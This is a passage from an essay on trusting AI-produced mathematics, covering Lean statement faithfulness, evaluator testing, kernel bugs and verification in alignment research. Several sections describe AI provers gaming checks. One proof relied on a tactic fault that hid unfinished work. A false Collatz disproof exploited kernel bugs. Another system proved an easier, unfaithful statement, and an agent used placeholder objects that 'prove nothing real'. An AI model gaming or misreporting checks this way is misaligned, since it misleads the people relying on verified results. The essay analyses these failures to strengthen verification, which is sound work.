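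That proof would probably have failed. Mathlib's notion of a cluster point includes isolated points of the set, so every closed set equals its set of cluster points. The set {0} meets this condition but isn't perfect. If the older version uses Mathlib's notion, the exercise becomes trivial, because the original closed set can serve as the "perfect" set and the empty set as the countable one.

A proof that two statements are equivalent is informative only if it doesn't first prove both of them, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. For example, "2 + 2 = 4" is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. This is rarely a concern with open problems, since nobody can prove either version. With solved problems, it is safer to compare the definitions for every possible input, as with perfect sets.

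Two translators can also make the same mistake. If both had worked from the 1997 wording of Problem 124, their Lean statements would have been equivalent, and both would have lacked the hypothesis that Erdős omitted.

### Translation back into ordinary language

Someone who hasn't seen the original problem can translate the Lean statement into English, and someone else can compare the translation with the source. Yanahama and Sannai give the example of a system that is meant to formalize 3/2 = 1.5 but omits the type of number and produces 3/2 = 1, which is true for natural numbers in Lean. The back-translation would be something like "3 divided by 2, rounded down, is 1", which is clearly different from the original claim.

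This only works if the translator notices the rounding. In the FormalMATH problem about the smallest whole number *n* with 1/2 < *n*/9, a careless translator would translate the Lean inequality as "one half is less than *n* ninths". That matches the original problem exactly, but the Lean statement has a different answer because of the rounding.

A translator who recognises the problem may also correct an error in the formal statement without meaning to. The faulty CombiBench statement allowed all 997 points to be the same. A language model trained on the competition problem might still write "997 different points", and the English version would not show the error.

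### Static checkers and language models

Static checkers like those in the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues cost little to run and give the same result every time, but they miss most errors of meaning and raise many false alarms. To filter out the false alarms, the team had language models read the code around each warning and check whether the statement already excluded the flagged case. Gemini 3.0 Flash classified 83% of a hand-labelled set correctly, for nine cents. On the ProverBench benchmark, this kind of filtering reduced 427 findings to 277 without removing any confirmed error.

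They also recommend turning off Lean's auto-implicit feature, which can make Lean treat a mistyped name as a new variable and accept the statement. Lean then reports the mistyped name as an error immediately.

Language models can also compare a whole statement with its source. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested this on 92 problems whose errors they knew. They asked a model six questions about each problem, one for each type of error, for a total of 552 judgements. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, and its overall accuracy was 54.6%.

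If these rates cover all 552 judgements, there were about 84 real errors. GPT-5.2 found about 77 of them and raised roughly 240 false alarms. A program that always answered "no error" would have been right about 85% of the time but would have found none of the errors.

The results also depended on the type of error. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were correct. GPT-5.2 scored 0.54 on wrong definitions and 0.48 on missing or extra conditions, but only 0.15 on errors in translating the claim itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern. More recent models may do better.

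The automated judge in Ospanov and colleagues' 2025 study made the opposite error, accepting many translations that experts rejected. A strict judge like GPT-5.2 is more useful for screening, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will probably never look at a statement the judge wrongly approved. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about models trained to score how well a formal statement matches its source. Such a score may reduce the work of review, but it doesn't establish that the two mean the same thing.

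### Known cases and a second program for evaluators

The simplest test of an evaluator is to run it on candidates whose quality people already know. The evaluator should reproduce the published score of a record solution and reject candidates that break a rule.

The most useful bad cases are almost correct. An evaluator for matrix multiplication should accept Strassen's method and reject a copy with a single sign changed. For the three-circle program shown earlier, a test with two circles would show whether the programmer forgot to check the number of circles.

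But programmers can only test the cases they think of. A programmer might try *f*(*x*) = −1 and *f*(*x*) = −*x* on the evaluator that tests for negative values at 11 points, and it would correctly reject both but wrongly accept −sin²(10π*x*). Running the whole search on a problem with a known answer is a useful further test, and it revealed the error in the triangle-density evaluator.

**A second, exact implementation** can catch arithmetic errors. Suppose a bin has size 0.3 and the items have sizes 0.1 and 0.2. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3, so an evaluator may reject a packing that fits exactly. A second program that uses fractions would accept it, and the programmer could trace the disagreement to rounding.

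Both programs may still rest on the same wrong assumption. In the tiling problem from the 2025 Olympiad, a second program that also tested only perfect-square sizes would have given the same misleading score.

### Statements published before the solution

Another safeguard is to publish the formal statement before anyone has a solution. DeepMind's collection already contained statements of three famous problems when people announced solutions to them in 2026.

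According to the **Jacobian conjecture**, a polynomial map from *n*-dimensional space to itself has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its partial derivatives is the same non-zero number everywhere. This determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point. Adamczewski and Bloom report that on July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. *Formal Conjectures* reports that a formal proof using the existing Lean statement has confirmed the result.

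This counterexample doesn't depend much on Lean. Anyone with a computer algebra program can calculate the determinant, and two points that the map sends to the same place show that it has no inverse. The example extends to higher dimensions if the map leaves the additional coordinates unchanged, but it doesn't settle the conjecture in two dimensions.

The exact wording still matters. The conjecture is about number systems like the real or complex numbers. If a translator had written "every field", the formal statement would also cover arithmetic modulo a prime *p*. There, the polynomial *x* − *xᵖ* has derivative 1 − *pxᵖ*⁻¹, which equals 1, and it sends both 0 and 1 to 0. This one-line counterexample would disprove the formal statement but not the original conjecture.

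**The Hopf problem** is whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. Roughly, such a structure is a set of charts with three complex coordinates that cover the sphere and fit together as complex analysis requires. Alpöge announced that the sphere has one. Boris Alexeev then published a Lean proof of the existing statement in *Formal Conjectures*, which counts this result as confirmed too.

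The definitions matter more here. A translator has to decide, for example, whether the complex space must match the sphere only in its topology or also in its smooth structure. In six dimensions the two requirements are equivalent, but only because of a deep theorem. In seven dimensions, some spaces match the sphere's topology but not its smooth structure.

**The Navier–Stokes problem** asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid always have smooth solutions. It is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. The official description lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them:

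| | No external force | With a suitable smooth external force |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite space | A: smooth solutions always exist | C: a smooth solution can fail to exist |
| Space that repeats periodically | B: smooth solutions always exist | D: a smooth solution can fail to exist |

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. The Lean theorem in that proof is the statement from DeepMind's collection, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI changed only the imports, attributes, namespace and notation. Even a change of notation needs checking, because a Lean file can redefine a symbol. A program can check for this by comparing the two statements after Lean has expanded the notation.

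A month later, The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* still described the solution as a claim, and reported criticism of how AI companies verify and credit such results. An official decision is a long way off, because the Clay Institute's rules require at least two years since publication and general acceptance by mathematicians before a solution can win the prize. C and D also leave A and B open. The Lean statement follows the official wording, but the solution doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without an external force, which some may consider the real question.

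Publishing a statement in advance prevents solvers from adjusting it to fit the proof they have found. If a term has two meanings, like "convolution", somebody has to choose one before anyone knows which makes the problem easier. Advance publication also gives reviewers and provers time to look for mistakes. The collection keeps frozen versions and makes corrections only in later ones, so readers can see which wording existed before the solution.

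But a statement can be wrong from the start. DeepMind's version of Problem 124 already had an unintended extra hypothesis before Aristotle solved it. The collection also contains several variants of many problems. A solver can prove the easiest one and announce that the problem is solved, so readers still have to check which variant it proved.

### Statements that AI systems write and people read

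People wrote the collection's early statements entirely by hand. Most new submissions now come from contributors who use AI tools, including automatic translation systems. People increasingly approve statements instead of writing them.

Of the 68 statements in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, 50 came from DeepMind's collection. An autoformalization system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them. He was unusually well placed to do so because he had chosen the problems and knew their history.

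The text of a problem does not always determine its formal statement. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, but the benchmark accepts only proofs and disproofs, so Adamczewski and Bloom replaced the question with three conjectures, one for each number.

Approving a draft may be less reliable than writing one. The writer has to decide at every step whether a variable can be 0 or whether two points can coincide, but a reader can miss these questions if the draft looks right. Experts rejected about one in ten of Kimina's translations in the 2025 comparison, and at that rate 18 drafts would contain about two errors. Bloom could give each of the 18 his full attention, but that becomes harder with more drafts.

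### Who reads hundreds of statements?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The next day, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A kernel would have caught the sign error, but some of the revisions clarified conditions, which can change what a theorem claims.

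About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at the time. If each family has one main result, there are roughly 156 formal statements. At an hour each, one person could read them in about four working weeks. But the manuscripts cover number theory, operator algebras, statistical physics and the equations of fluids, and no one knows all these fields well enough to judge every statement. The other results take even longer to review, because someone has to check the proofs too.

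OpenAI had already released ten results in August, with Lean proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the files list twelve main theorems, so a reader can check the translation by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The files give the review status as "agent-reviewed", which presumably means that AI agents did the reviewing. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI writes that its staff helped formalize the proofs and that it takes responsibility for their correctness. This doesn't make clear whether an outside expert has read the twelve statements.

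For the October release, OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians, which has not endorsed the findings. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had asked AI companies to disclose the prompts behind such results. OpenAI did not publish them, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A prompt normally contains the problem as the company posed it, so without the prompts outsiders can compare a theorem with the literature but not with the question the model received. Jiang and colleagues recommend that research claims come with records of the target statement, any human interventions and the review history.

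People can do some of this reading in advance. According to Epoch AI's page on FrontierMath Erdős, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by October 29, many of them through OpenAI's release. These problems already had public Lean statements that Bloom had selected or reviewed. If a proof uses a different formal statement, someone can try to prove the two equivalent instead of starting again from Erdős's papers. This doesn't help with results on questions that nobody had formalized before.

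The definitions behind the statements may also get less human attention. Mathlib's maintainers review every contribution. Lean Pool, a newer library listed in the Lean package directory Reservoir, relies instead on automatic style checks and the judgement of language models. It contains 129 projects and about 900,000 lines of code. A reviewer who trusts Mathlib's definitions would have less reason to trust those in a library like Lean Pool.

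### Every check needs something to compare with

Each of these methods compares the specification with something else:

| Method | What the specification is compared with |
|---|---|
| Expert review | The reviewer's understanding of the source |
| Test lemmas | Facts that the contributor expects to be true |
| Attempted proofs and disproofs | People's expectations about the answer and its difficulty |
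| Equivalence proof | Another formal statement |
| Translation back | The source text, as two readers understand it |
| Static checker | A list of known mistakes |
| Language model | The source text, as the model interprets it |
| Known cases for an evaluator | Answers that people have already judged |
| Second implementation | Another program |

The intended claim isn't in the second column, because it exists only in people's minds until someone writes it down. Even if a formal statement matches the English text, someone still has to ask whether the English text expresses what its author meant. However many checks there are, the last one is always a person reading a text and judging that it is right.

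Several imperfect checks can together catch most errors if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a collection has 100 unfaithful statements, of which 94 misrepresent the source and six copy a mistake from it. This is roughly the ratio among the 291 repairs in DeepMind's collection. Three independent comparisons with the source that each catch 80% of the misrepresentations would together miss fewer than one of the 94 on average. They would miss all six copied mistakes, which no comparison with the source can find, so these would make up almost all the remaining errors. In practice, the checks are not fully independent, especially if the same language model writes, translates and reviews the statement.

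Finding the remaining errors takes someone who knows the older papers, or the person who posed the problem. Sometimes the original problem is itself incomplete. Erdős Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial *f* of degree *k* has infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (*k* − 2)th power of any prime. Contributors trying to formalize it found that it needed several more conditions. For instance, if some prime's (*k* − 2)th power divides every value of *f*, the answer is trivially no. Bloom's website now includes the conditions, so anyone who checked a Lean statement against the old wording has to check it again against the new one.

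## Does automatic verification remove the need to trust the AI?

If a stranger claims that 8,633 is 89 × 97, nobody has to trust the stranger, because anyone can multiply the two numbers. Advocates of automatic verification make a similar argument about AI systems. It has four premises:

1. The checker accepts only outputs that meet the specification.
2. The AI neither wrote nor altered the specification.
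3. The specification is faithful.
4. The announced claim is no stronger than the specification.

If all four hold, the announced claim is true, and nobody has to trust the AI in order to believe it.

The claim can be true even if the AI wrote the specification, because whether a specification is faithful doesn't depend on who wrote it. Premise 2 matters for the conclusion about trust because, if the AI wrote the specification, people may have no reason to think it is faithful except the AI's own work.

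### Faults in and around the checker

Lean's kernel is small, but its verdict reaches the user through a lot of other software. Some ways of checking a proof also assume that its author is honest. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious, presumably as a precaution. It describes four checks, from the weakest to the strictest:

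| Check | What it shows | What it still takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | Honest authors of imported files, and no false axioms |
| List of axioms | Nothing the theorem depends on is unfinished or uses extra axioms | Honest authors of imported files |
| lean4checker | The kernel accepted the stored proofs a second time | Nobody changed how Lean reads the statement or tampered with the computer |
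| Comparator | The proof is of exactly the statement in a separate, trusted file | Lean's logic and kernel, Comparator itself and its sandbox |

A sandbox is an environment that prevents a program from affecting the rest of the computer. All four checks also depend on the formal statement meaning what people think it means. Someone who looks only at the tick marks is still trusting the AI not to have bypassed the kernel.

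DeepSeek-Prover-V2 bypassed the Lean kernel's normal check in a few cases. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a faulty proof-search tactic could report success without the usual warning about an unfinished proof, even though no theorem had passed that check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three of the system's claimed proofs depended on this fault, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench.

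In reinforcement learning, a proof that depends on such a fault earns the same reward as a real one, so the system may learn to produce more of these faulty proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained this way will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but AlphaEvolve's search found flaws in evaluators in much the same way. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also write that Comparator does not address this fault, which seems too pessimistic, because Comparator checks for a finished theorem with the required statement, and here there was none.

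**Compiled code** is another way around the kernel. Lean allows a proof to hand a long calculation to compiled code, which runs much faster than the kernel. Someone might do this to check all 130,816 pairs in FunSearch's cap set. The kernel then accepts the answer without checking it. This enlarges the trusted base (everything that must be right for an accepted result to mean what people take it to mean) to include the whole compiler and every place where a library replaces a definition with faster code. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, bugs in these parts have led to proofs of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction.

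Proofs that rely on Lean's compiler are easy to spot, because Lean lists that reliance as an extra axiom. The Lean Language Reference describes the method as generally trustworthy inside well-tested tactics, but external checkers can't recheck the calculation. Benchmarks that allow only Lean's three standard axioms reject these proofs, even correct ones.

### SafeVerify and Comparator

SafeVerify and Comparator are designed for submissions from people or AI systems that may be trying to cheat. SafeVerify compares two compiled files, one with the statement and a placeholder for the proof, and one with the submission. According to its entry on Reservoir, it runs the contents of both files through the kernel again and allows only the three standard axioms. Adamczewski adds that the submission must use the same statement and definitions, so an AI can't make a conjecture easy by redefining a word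 in it.

SafeVerify does not protect against code that tampers with the computer while Lean is compiling the proof. For OEIS Open, Adamczewski therefore used three separate containers without network access. The AI worked in the first container, and only the text of the proof left it. Lean compiled the proof in the second container, and SafeVerify checked it in the third.

Comparator compiles the submission in its own sandbox and checks the exported proof outside that sandbox. Its Reservoir entry lists correct kernel code among its assumptions. Users can also turn on nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. With both the kernel and nanoda checking the proof, only one of them has to be correct.

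SafeVerify and Comparator disagreed about Claude Opus 4.8's results on OEIS Open. SafeVerify counted 147 solved conjectures and Comparator counted 144. The difference came from defective Lean statements and SafeVerify's resource limits, not from a wrong proof by the model. Still, whether the model scored 30% or 29% depends on which checker the organisers chose.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

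In July 2026, Lean's kernel turned out to have serious bugs. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on July 22. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), the bug could make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if malicious code ran in the same process, so Comparator was not affected.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

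The disproof was wrong. It used a second kernel bug, a missing check on part of certain definitions. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that this bug also worked against Comparator. According to an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug on July 28, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

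The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. A third checker, Lean4Lean, had the same bug as the kernel because that part of its code was ported from the kernel. In a presentation on the language, Lean (2026) argues that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Comparing kernels works well against accidental errors. If each of two checkers wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a trillion. But whoever or whatever wrote this disproof had fitted it to both bugs, so the errors were not independent and the probabilities cannot be multiplied.

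In the account skybrian quotes, Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available. If he is right, stronger AI systems will be more likely to find bugs in checkers, but developers can use the same systems to find those bugs first, as Hulin did.

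The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had similar bugs. These bugs cast little doubt on ordinary proofs. Lean's normal interface catches the faulty definitions that the Collatz disproof needed, so a mathematician could not have triggered the bug by accident. Once a bug is fixed, anyone can recheck old proofs on the corrected kernel, which takes only computer time. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for Lean if the checker is up to date and accounts for dishonest submissions. Evaluators have no shared kernel, so their users have to establish Premise 1 again for every problem.

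### When the AI writes the statement

An AI system can also get a proof accepted by changing the problem. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one without proving that the two are equivalent. Comparator prevents this if a person has stored the right statement in a separate file. Someone who asks a chatbot to state and prove a theorem in Lean has no such file.

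If a person writes the statement, a mistake by the AI can keep it from finding a proof but can't change what it has to prove. If the AI also drafts the statement, a mistake can produce a false success. Suppose a system drafts ten Lean versions of an open problem. Nine are faithful but too hard for it to prove, and one is easy because it omits a condition. If the system reports whichever version it manages to prove, it will report the unfaithful one. This can happen without any dishonesty if the system is rewarded for finished proofs.

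*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to prevent such errors by dividing the work among AI agents. People supply the theorems they want proved. One agent drafts the Lean statements and an outline of the proof. Another compares each main theorem with the version people supplied, but can't edit anything. Other agents prove the individual steps but can't change the statements they are proving, and a further agent repairs faulty statements.

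These precautions caught mistakes. One draft was meant to express a property of a particular random process, but a process that never moves also satisfied it, so the draft imposed no real condition. An agent reported the problem before anyone built on the draft.

The system did worse when Zhang and colleagues asked it to formalize OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The disproof uses number theory that Mathlib lacks. The system used a dummy object in place of a number field, a basic object of that theory, and completed the key step with placeholder values. The result passed every automatic check but, Zhang and colleagues write, "proves nothing real". The run then stalled because later steps needed an actual number field, so it never produced a false theorem. An argument with fewer later steps might not have exposed the substitution.

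All the agents in these runs used the same model, GPT-5.5, so a misunderstanding in the draft could recur in the review. When an AI writes the statement, premise 2 is false. People can repair the argument by reading the draft themselves, but then their own reading is their reason to believe the draft is faithful. That reading is necessary because 14 of 100 sampled statements in DeepMind's collection were unfaithful, and 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers missed the intended problem.

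### Was the 48-multiplication method new?

AlphaEvolve's evaluator contained no information about earlier methods, so it could not establish that multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications was a record. Novikov and colleagues call the method the first improvement on Strassen's in 56 years "in this setting", which limits the claim to 4×4 complex matrices.

In 1968, a year before Strassen's paper, Shmuel Winograd published a trick for multiplying a row of one matrix by a column of another. If the row is *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄ and the column is *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃, *y*₄, the first half of the result is

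*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂.

This seems to replace two multiplications with three. But *x*₁*x*₂ depends only on the row and *y*₁*y*₂ only on the column, so both can be reused. For two 4×4 matrices, the count is:

- 2 multiplications for each of the 16 entries of the product, or 32
- 2 for each of the 4 rows, or 8
- 2 for each of the 4 columns, or 8

The total is 48. In 1970, Abraham Waksman reduced it to 46. So methods with 48 or fewer multiplications had existed for matrices of complex numbers for more than half a century.

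Winograd's formula works only if *y*₂*x*₂ equals *x*₂*y*₂, which is true of numbers but not, in general, of matrices. Strassen's method and AlphaEvolve's never change the order of a multiplication, so the entries of the matrices they multiply can themselves be matrices. A program can therefore cut a 64×64 matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, cut each block in the same way, and use either method at all three levels. That takes 49³ = 117,649 multiplications with Strassen's method and 48³ = 110,592 with AlphaEvolve's. Winograd's formula, applied directly to the whole matrices, takes 135,168, and the gap widens as the matrices grow.

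In 2022, Google DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. This method can also handle blocks, but it only works modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed AlphaEvolve's method into one that uses only rational coefficients. Their version therefore saves a multiplication for real matrices too, which AlphaEvolve's original probably did not.

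| Method | Multiplications | Works for | Works on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Real and complex numbers | No |
| Strassen, 1969 | 49 | Real and complex numbers | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | Real and complex numbers | No |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Numbers modulo 2 | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025 | 48 | Real and complex numbers | Yes |

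AlphaEvolve's method seems to have been the first with fewer than 49 multiplications that works for complex numbers and on blocks. The evaluator specified this more precisely than most summaries of the result do. It required every multiplication to have entries of the first matrix on one side and entries of the second on the other. Winograd's formula also uses fewer than 49 multiplications, but it breaks this rule because it adds *x*₁ and *y*₂ before multiplying. The shortened claim that AlphaEvolve set a record for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices is therefore false, even though the specification was sound.

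Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, calls this kind of step from a supported claim to a stronger, unsupported one "claim drift". Li proposes that researchers identify, alongside every result, a stronger claim that the evidence does not support. For AlphaEvolve, the supported claim would be that the method is correct and uses 48 multiplications, and the unsupported claim would be that nobody had done this before. Evidence for novelty has to come from the literature, which people or other AI systems have to search.

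### Judging importance

Even a proof of a problem that was certainly open may contain little that is new. Adamczewski and Bloom write that a famously difficult problem may need only a small change, which everyone had missed, to an existing method, and that experts can take a long time to tell such a change from a significant new idea. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved were obscure, and their solutions adapted well-known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom name three exceptions, Problems 90, 146 and 183, which had been the subject of many papers.

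The First Proof project tried to assess such qualities directly. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on them, and thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 resulting submissions for correctness, novelty, presentation and accuracy of citations. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed. As Adamczewski and Bloom point out, these judgements are subjective, and referees must repeat the work for every new system. A kernel can recheck proofs without human help, but it can't judge their importance because nobody knows how to define that in Lean.

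### Trust in a few readable lines

The case for automatic verification is strongest when the proof is long and the statement is short. In *LeanMarathon*, the finished files for seven theorems contain about 23,000 lines of Lean. Someone who wants to rely on the theorems can let the kernel check nearly all of these lines instead of reading them.

Erdős Problem 1196, for example, is about primitive sets, in which no number divides another. The primes are one such set. Suppose every member of a primitive set is at least *x*, and add up 1/(*a* log *a*) for all members *a*. The theorem is that the sum is at most 1 + *C*/log *x* for some constant *C*. The statement takes a few lines, while the Lean file with the proof has 3,988. If another AI system found a million-line proof, the statement would be just as short and no harder to read.

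The Lean version also gives readers detail that an ordinary paper leaves out. The paper's proof of Problem 1217 takes about 62 lines of prose, and the Lean version breaks it into about 84 pieces. One step, described in the paper as "a routine calculation", became about 14 lemmas. In another paper that the system formalized, the published proof relied on a lower bound for every term in part of a sequence, but one of those terms could fall below that bound. An agent noticed the gap while trying to prove the step in Lean, and another agent repaired it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the gap was in the proof's core argument.

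Automatic verification removes the need to trust the AI as a prover, but people may still depend on it if it also wrote the formal statement, searched the literature or described the result.

### Trust in definitions and machines

Critics can reply that this only moves the trust, because the readable lines use terms defined elsewhere. The first Lean version of Problem 1196 had a fault of this kind. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that does not converge, and 0 is less than 1 + *C*/log *x*, so the bound would have held even for a sum that grew without limit. The system later added the condition that the sum converges. Erdős had proved in 1935 that it always does for primitive sets, so the condition excludes nothing. But a mathematician who read the first version without knowing the convention would have thought it established a finite bound by itself.

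Randy Pollack argued in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) that a simple, independent checker can determine whether a file contains a proof of a given formal statement, but a human reader has to understand the statement's definitions and notation to know what it means. Freek Wiedijk showed in *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) that the display matters too, because several proof assistants could print a proved theorem in a form that looks like a false one.

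Pollack's distinction supports the critics, but people have better reason to trust Mathlib's definitions than an AI's argument. Thousands of theorems use the same definition of a prime number, and a mistake in it would make some of them impossible to prove. People can also learn a convention once and apply it to every later theorem, whichever AI system proves it. These advantages disappear when an AI writes new definitions for a single project, as with the dummy number field.

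The computer is also part of the trusted base. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is abstract, but not about a program running on a machine, which is a physical process. Ten computer scientists replied in an angry letter that nobody working on verification claimed to prove that hardware would never fail.

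Both sides were partly right, and the difference matters more for some AI results than for others. The kernel is a program on a physical machine, so its output is, strictly speaking, only evidence that a proof exists. But anyone can repeat the check on other computers, and a hardware fault is unlikely to give the same wrong answer on all of them. By contrast, the value of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule depends on what happens in real data centres, so a proof about the rule could not have replaced Google's measurement of the 0.7% gain.

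### Acceptance as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a more radical objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem by discussing its proof, simplifying it, finding other proofs and using the theorem in their own work. Publishing a proof only starts this process. They argued that formal proofs about computer programs could never go through it, because they are too long and dull for anyone to want to read. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line verification and the word "VERIFIED".

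Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that a general election can't decide which. He was right about the proof itself. *LeanMarathon* produced files about as long as those De Millo and his colleagues thought absurd, and their length is no longer a reason for doubt. But De Millo and his colleagues also argued that people's requirements for a program are informal while the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal too. That argument applies equally to a Lean statement, even when a kernel has checked the proof.

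A social process also determines which Lean proofs people look at. Rute (2025) explained on the Lean community's chat server when he thinks a claimed proof of a famous problem deserves attention. He would not rule out a proof that assumes an important earlier result as an axiom, but he said every axiom "makes the proof twice as hard to trust". He also warned about AI-written proofs that use peculiarities of Lean to look valid, although he had rarely seen them.

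The false Collatz disproof shows the value of such suspicion. The kernel and an independent checker had both accepted it, but a refutation of such a famous conjecture was bound to attract scrutiny, and the bug was public within three days. If an AI system had instead used the same bug to prove an obscure conjecture in OEIS Open that everyone already expected to be true, nobody would have had much reason to look for a mistake. The false proof would probably have counted as a success until someone reran it on a corrected kernel.

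## Relying on verified results in AI alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. If AI systems do more of this research, people will have to judge safety results from systems whose own alignment is uncertain. One proposal is to treat these systems as mathematicians can treat AlphaProof, which nobody has to trust as long as somebody else can verify its results.

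Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out an early and ambitious version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want AI systems to come with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the safety specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't

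It doesn't matter how anyone built the AI system or whether anyone can interpret it. Max Tegmark and his co-authors write that finding a proof is like finding a needle in a haystack, but a few hundred lines of code can check one, so "humans need not understand the system or proof". Tegmark gives a small example in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated method turned a neural network that adds numbers into ordinary code, and his team then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly.

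In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) argue that AI agents can work on known failures comparatively safely because tests chosen in advance decide whether a fix has succeeded. The test scores take the place of a proof, so the verdict doesn't depend on people's open-ended judgement.

Safety for an AI system is much harder to define than addition, whose meaning everyone agrees on.

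### A heater that never does anything harmful

Dalrymple and colleagues would like to prove, among other properties, that an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly harm a human. Proving this requires someone to define "harmful" in terms of the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls a gas heater and an air vent in a flat. The world model tracks the temperature in whole degrees. Each hour, heating adds 2 degrees with the vent closed and 1 degree with it open, and the flat loses 1 degree when the heater is off. An action is harmful if it makes the flat colder than 16 degrees or hotter than 26. In Lean:

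```
structure Action where
  heaterOn : Bool
  ventOpen : Bool

def after (T : ℤ) (a : Action) : ℤ :=
  if a.heaterOn then (if a.ventOpen then T + 1 else T + 2) else T - 1

def Harmful (T : ℤ) (a : Action) : Prop :=
  after T a < 16 ∨ 26 < after T a

def policy (T : ℤ) : Action :=
  { heaterOn := decide (T ≤ 18), ventOpen := false }

def temp : ℕ → ℤ
  | 0 => 20
  | t + 1 => after (temp t) (policy (temp t))

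theorem never_harmful : ∀ t, ¬ Harmful (temp t) (policy (temp t)) := by
  sorry
```

The system turns the heater on at 18 degrees or below and always keeps the vent closed. The theorem is true and easy to prove, because the temperature cycles forever from 20 to 19 to 18 and back to 20.

But a gas heater in a flat with a closed vent can fill the rooms with carbon monoxide. The world model has no variable for carbon monoxide, so in the model closing the vent only warms the flat faster, and the theorem would still be true if the gas killed everyone there.

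To add the missing effect, suppose each hour of heating with the vent closed adds 50 parts per million of carbon monoxide, none of it escapes, and any level above 100 counts as harmful. The heater runs in the third, sixth and ninth hours, so the level reaches 150 in the ninth hour. The new version of the theorem is false, although the system behaves exactly as before.

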